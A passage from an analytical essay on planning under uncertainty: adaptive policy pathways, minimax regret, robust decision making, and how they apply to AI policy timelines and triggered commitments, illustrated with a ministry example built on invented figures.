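Managers in the Colorado simulations followed simple rules for adding measures. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a fuller method for planning such changes and illustrates it with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners estimate when each action will reach its *tipping point*, where it no longer meets their goals. They then draw a metro-style map showing which other actions they could switch to at that point.

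In one simple example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Of the four possible replacements, A and D would work for the rest of the century in every scenario. B would last only about five years before planners had to switch again. C would also last the century, except in one scenario, where planners would have to switch to one of the others. C might still be the right choice if it is much cheaper than A and D and that scenario is unlikely.

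The dates need only be roughly right. For instance, planners can work with an estimate that an action will last between 40 and 60 years, most likely 50. They also choose signposts to watch and give each one a *trigger*, the value at which they will act. For the Colorado, the level of Lake Mead was a signpost, and its trigger was the level at which managers would add another measure.

On von Fintel's interpretation, the advice "if S, run a crash programme" applies once people learn that S is true. A plan to change course when an indicator reaches a certain level puts this into practice. People are less likely to drop the condition from such a plan, because the plan makes no sense without it.

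### A rule that lets the worst case back in

A planner who wants to avoid probabilities altogether can use *minimax regret*, a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. *Regret* is how far an option falls short of the best option in the same scenario. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. These are the regrets for the ministry's invented figures:

| Option | Regret if S is true | Regret if S is false | Largest regret |
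|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Steady institution-building | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Mixed plan | 40 | 4 | 40 |

Minimax regret therefore selects the crash programme, which has an expected value of −8 when S has a 10% chance. It would do so even if S had a one-in-a-million chance, because the calculation doesn't use the probability of S. An official who adopted the rule because they doubted their ability to forecast would act almost exactly like one who believed S.

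The ministry can still use regret if it weights each regret by the probability of its scenario. At a 10% chance of S, the average regret is 31.5 for the crash programme, 9 for steady institution-building and 7.6 for the mixed plan, so the mixed plan has the lowest average regret as well as the highest expected value. Maximin, which ignores probabilities, also selected the mixed plan from the same table. But any rule that ignores probabilities gives unlikely scenarios as much weight as likely ones, so a planner who uses one should check the result when one of the scenarios is very unlikely.

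Analysts who use robust decision making sometimes apply minimax regret, but they more often look for a plan that keeps regret below an acceptable level in as many futures as possible. This makes a single extreme future less important. In an early study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert used this approach to compare a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with subsidies for clean technology. The tax alone did better if new technologies spread easily and climate change did little damage, but usually only slightly. Otherwise, the combination did much better. In the ministry's table, the mixed plan compares with steady institution-building in the same way.

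### Whether people choose better

Few researchers have tested whether such methods improve decisions. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and an uncertain future. Some used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and others used one that presented it as forecasts. The scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures.

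Planners commonly think that scenarios help people redesign their choices and come up with additional options, according to Columbia University's description of the project, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. The study was partly meant to test this idea, but the two groups explored the options in similar ways and differed only in what they chose. Gong and her co-authors attribute this difference largely to the scenario group paying more attention to worst-case futures.

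The result is good evidence that presenting scenarios changes what people choose, but it doesn't show whether they choose better. Suppose the worst future for the fishery has a 1% chance. A strategy that protects against it may not be worthwhile, and people who choose it because the worst future caught their attention have made a mistake. If the chance is 30%, the same people have probably chosen well. The explanation experiments also suggest that people who study a worst case closely may come to think it more likely.

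Other evidence is thin. Phadnis (2017) reports finding only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with student participants. Two tested whether scenarios made people more confident, but they reached opposite conclusions. In the third, people who used scenarios were less swayed by how a problem was worded and rated their own decisions more highly, though those ratings don't show that the decisions were better.

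Experience with real plans is also hard to interpret. Haasnoot and her co-authors cite Dewar and others, who remarked that following a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works unless a competing plan runs alongside it. The Colorado basin, for example, has no second river that could be managed in the old way for comparison. So Haasnoot and her co-authors tried their method on a simulated version of a real Dutch problem, and concluded that it was worth using and testing further.

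Many organisations have yet to try these methods. *Lost in Projection*, a 2026 review of climate risk assessments, found only two that used robustness or adaptive planning in their decisions. One was Gibraltar's, which advised basing action on the territory's vulnerabilities instead of on one expected emissions scenario. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* quotes Maru and Smith, who noted that research on climate adaptation had improved planning but had so far had little effect on what people built or did.

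### Measures that help whenever AI arrives

In AI policy, people have made less formal attempts to find robust actions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the problem in his newsletter in March 2025. He thought powerful AI would probably arrive before the end of the current US presidential term, but he worried about promoting policies that would make sense only if he was right. Clark (2025), in *What if the timelines are correct?*, listed measures he had supported because they would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

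- building up independent organisations that test AI systems
- helping governments monitor AI's effects on the economy
- investing in chip factories and electricity generation
- improving security at the leading AI companies

The actions Clark called "no regret" would meet Savage's definition only if no alternative would do more good in any scenario. If a government spends its whole AI budget on economic statistics, the statistics will be useful on every timeline, but spending the money on something else might have done more good. One of Clark's measures, adding more chips and electricity, might also bring powerful AI sooner, which would be a disadvantage for anyone who wants more time to prepare. The other three are less likely to have that effect.

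Another candidate is *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and argue that it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making the leading companies' models safe won't be enough, because people will be able to do harm with other models. A hospital that can keep treating patients while its computers are down is better protected against an attack using any model, and against an ordinary power cut.

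Some of this work is already urgent, whatever we assume about future AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. Backup systems for a power grid that relies on AI would be worth having even if AI never improved again.

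But the case for resilience also depends on an assumption. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will determine how quickly society is transformed. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). People who expect superintelligence to overcome these human and organisational limits will doubt that well-prepared hospitals could make much difference.

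Kapoor and his co-authors plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI automating its own development. Dewar would call these tests signposts. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written.

### When the list is too short

Clark raised the most important objection to his own list. He was increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and he said his measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if it did.

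In that case, he thought, governments and companies might need to take actions that they would probably regret if AI took longer. One is security so strict that it makes life at AI companies extremely unpleasant. This would slow progress, and companies might later abandon the measures and end up less secure. Another is to require independent testing before companies release a model, which would add costs and could provoke the kind of political backlash that Clark had seen in California in 2024. A third is to publicise or demonstrate specific dangers. If those dangers didn't occur, officials might ignore later warnings, and the publicity could also inspire somebody to cause the harm it described.

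None of these would appear on a list of measures that help on every timeline. Similarly, if the ministry accepted only options that do better than nothing in both scenarios, it would rule out the crash programme, which scores −20 if S is false. At a 10% chance of S, ruling it out is the right decision. At 60%, the crash programme has an expected value of 52 and the mixed plan only 40.4, so the rule would lower the ministry's expected value by 11.6 points. Insisting on measures that never do harm is therefore safe only when the scenarios that call for harsher measures are unlikely enough.

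The most robust of the available options may still not be good enough, as the Colorado study also found. In many of its futures, none of the measures it considered would have kept the system working acceptably. Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline in the water supply was about 30%, the states would probably need something more drastic, such as water markets, new pricing or new technologies.

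A *triggered commitment* is a promise by a government or company to take a costly measure later if tests show that AI can do some specified thing. Several AI companies have published safety policies of this kind, which require stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain threshold. A legislature could do the same with Clark's compulsory testing by passing a law now that takes effect only when the trigger occurs. If AI progress is slow, companies never bear most of the cost.

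The ministry can estimate what such a commitment is worth. The complete version of the memo already names a signpost, an independent evaluator's confirmation that AI systems have completed several research projects unaided. Suppose the evaluator would confirm this 80% of the time if S is true and 10% of the time if S is false. The ministry waits for the result, then launches the crash programme if the evaluator confirms it and chooses steady institution-building if not. The possible outcomes are a correct alarm, a missed alarm, a false alarm and a correct all-clear:

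(0.08 × 100) + (0.02 × 10) + (0.09 × −20) + (0.81 × 15) = 18.55

That is 2.65 points more than the mixed plan, whereas certain knowledge would add 7.6 points. The ministry should wait for the evaluator only if waiting loses less than 2.65 points.

Waiting could easily do more harm than that. If a country needs 18 months to hire and train testers, and AI automates AI research six months after the signpost appears, the law takes effect a year too late. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that we are very unlikely to know when transformative AI will arrive until it is upon us, when only blunt and ineffective responses will be left. The ministry could choose an earlier signpost, which would cause more false alarms. Or it could take a hedging action by starting the slow work now, drafting the rules and training some of the testers.

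The choice of test also affects when a trigger goes off. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. A trigger based on programming problems might therefore go off years before AI could run a research project, while one based on open-ended research might give almost no warning. Whoever made the commitment may also want to change the trigger as it gets close, because that is when keeping the commitment starts to require sacrifices.

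Not every person or organisation has to choose a robust action. Ord recommends thinking about the whole portfolio of work on AI risk. One group can prepare for AI to arrive within three years while another builds a research field that will take ten, and together they cover both cases even though each has made a bet. This works for projects that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, but less well for compulsory testing or extreme security, because everyone bears the burden of a measure that one group thinks necessary.

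### Which futures get counted

The main objection to all these methods is that the answer depends on which futures the analysts include and how finely they divide them. The ministry can see this by giving every scenario on its list equal weight, a common approach when nobody knows the probabilities:

| Scenarios on the list | Weight on S | Option with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| S and "not S" | 50% | Crash programme (40) |
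| S and three later periods | 25% | Mixed plan (23.25) |
| S and nineteen later periods | 5% | Steady institution-building (14.75) |

The options and their values are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how many scenarios the ministry divides the future without S into, and each of the three options comes out best once.

Using thousands of futures doesn't solve this problem. The Colorado study's 23,508 futures pair 1,959 sequences of river flow with 12 combinations of demand and dam operation. If climate modellers had supplied 500 more dry sequences, existing policy would have failed in a larger share of futures, but a drought would have been no more likely. RCP8.5's ranking above 90% of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy was misleading for the same reason.

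Minimax regret avoids this difficulty, because splitting a scenario into identical pieces leaves the largest regret unchanged. But it is very sensitive to which scenarios are on the list. Suppose somebody at the ministry adds a future in which AI progress stalls completely. The crash programme does even more harm there, scoring −30, while the other options score the same as they do whenever S is false. The crash programme's largest regret rises from 35 to 45, so the rule now selects the mixed plan, however unlikely the stall is.

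Planners leave some possible futures out of their scenarios. Dewar's book opens with US officers in 1940 trying to imagine events that could lead to war. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea. Dewar accepts that his method can't guarantee a complete set of scenarios, but he thinks planners are more likely to consider the ones that matter most if they start from a plan's most important and vulnerable assumptions.

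Defenders of robust decision making can reply that a computer will test combinations that nobody in the room would have suggested. *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* (2026) credits the method with exposing unexpected ways for plans to fail. In the climate policy study, Robalino and Lempert based their main results on only a few of the model's 30 uncertain inputs, so they had a program search the rest for plausible futures that would contradict their conclusions. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

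That is a serious test, but the program could search only the inputs that people had put into the model. Hobbhahn's plan for early AI, for example, didn't include the possibility that governments will act. If a model also leaves that out, running it a million times won't reveal what government action could achieve. The 2026 paper suggests that its method might complement robust decision making at this early stage, when people frame the problem.

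Dividing the future more finely does less harm if analysts consider probabilities at the end. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* describes an analysis of whether the Port of Los Angeles should invest in protection against rising seas. The analysts first worked out the conditions in which the investment would pay for itself, then how probable those conditions would have to be to justify it, and finally examined the scientific evidence on their probability. Their recommendation was similar to that of a conventional analysis that used probabilities from the start.

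The thresholds of 7% and 44% serve the same purpose for the ministry. They remain fixed whether officials divide "not S" into three periods or nineteen, provided that each option does equally well in every period and the periods' probabilities add up to the probability of "not S". People find the second condition hard to meet, as Tetlock's experts did with their scenarios for Canada. If the ministry adds scenarios to its list, it should therefore check that the probabilities still total 100% before comparing the chance of S with the thresholds.
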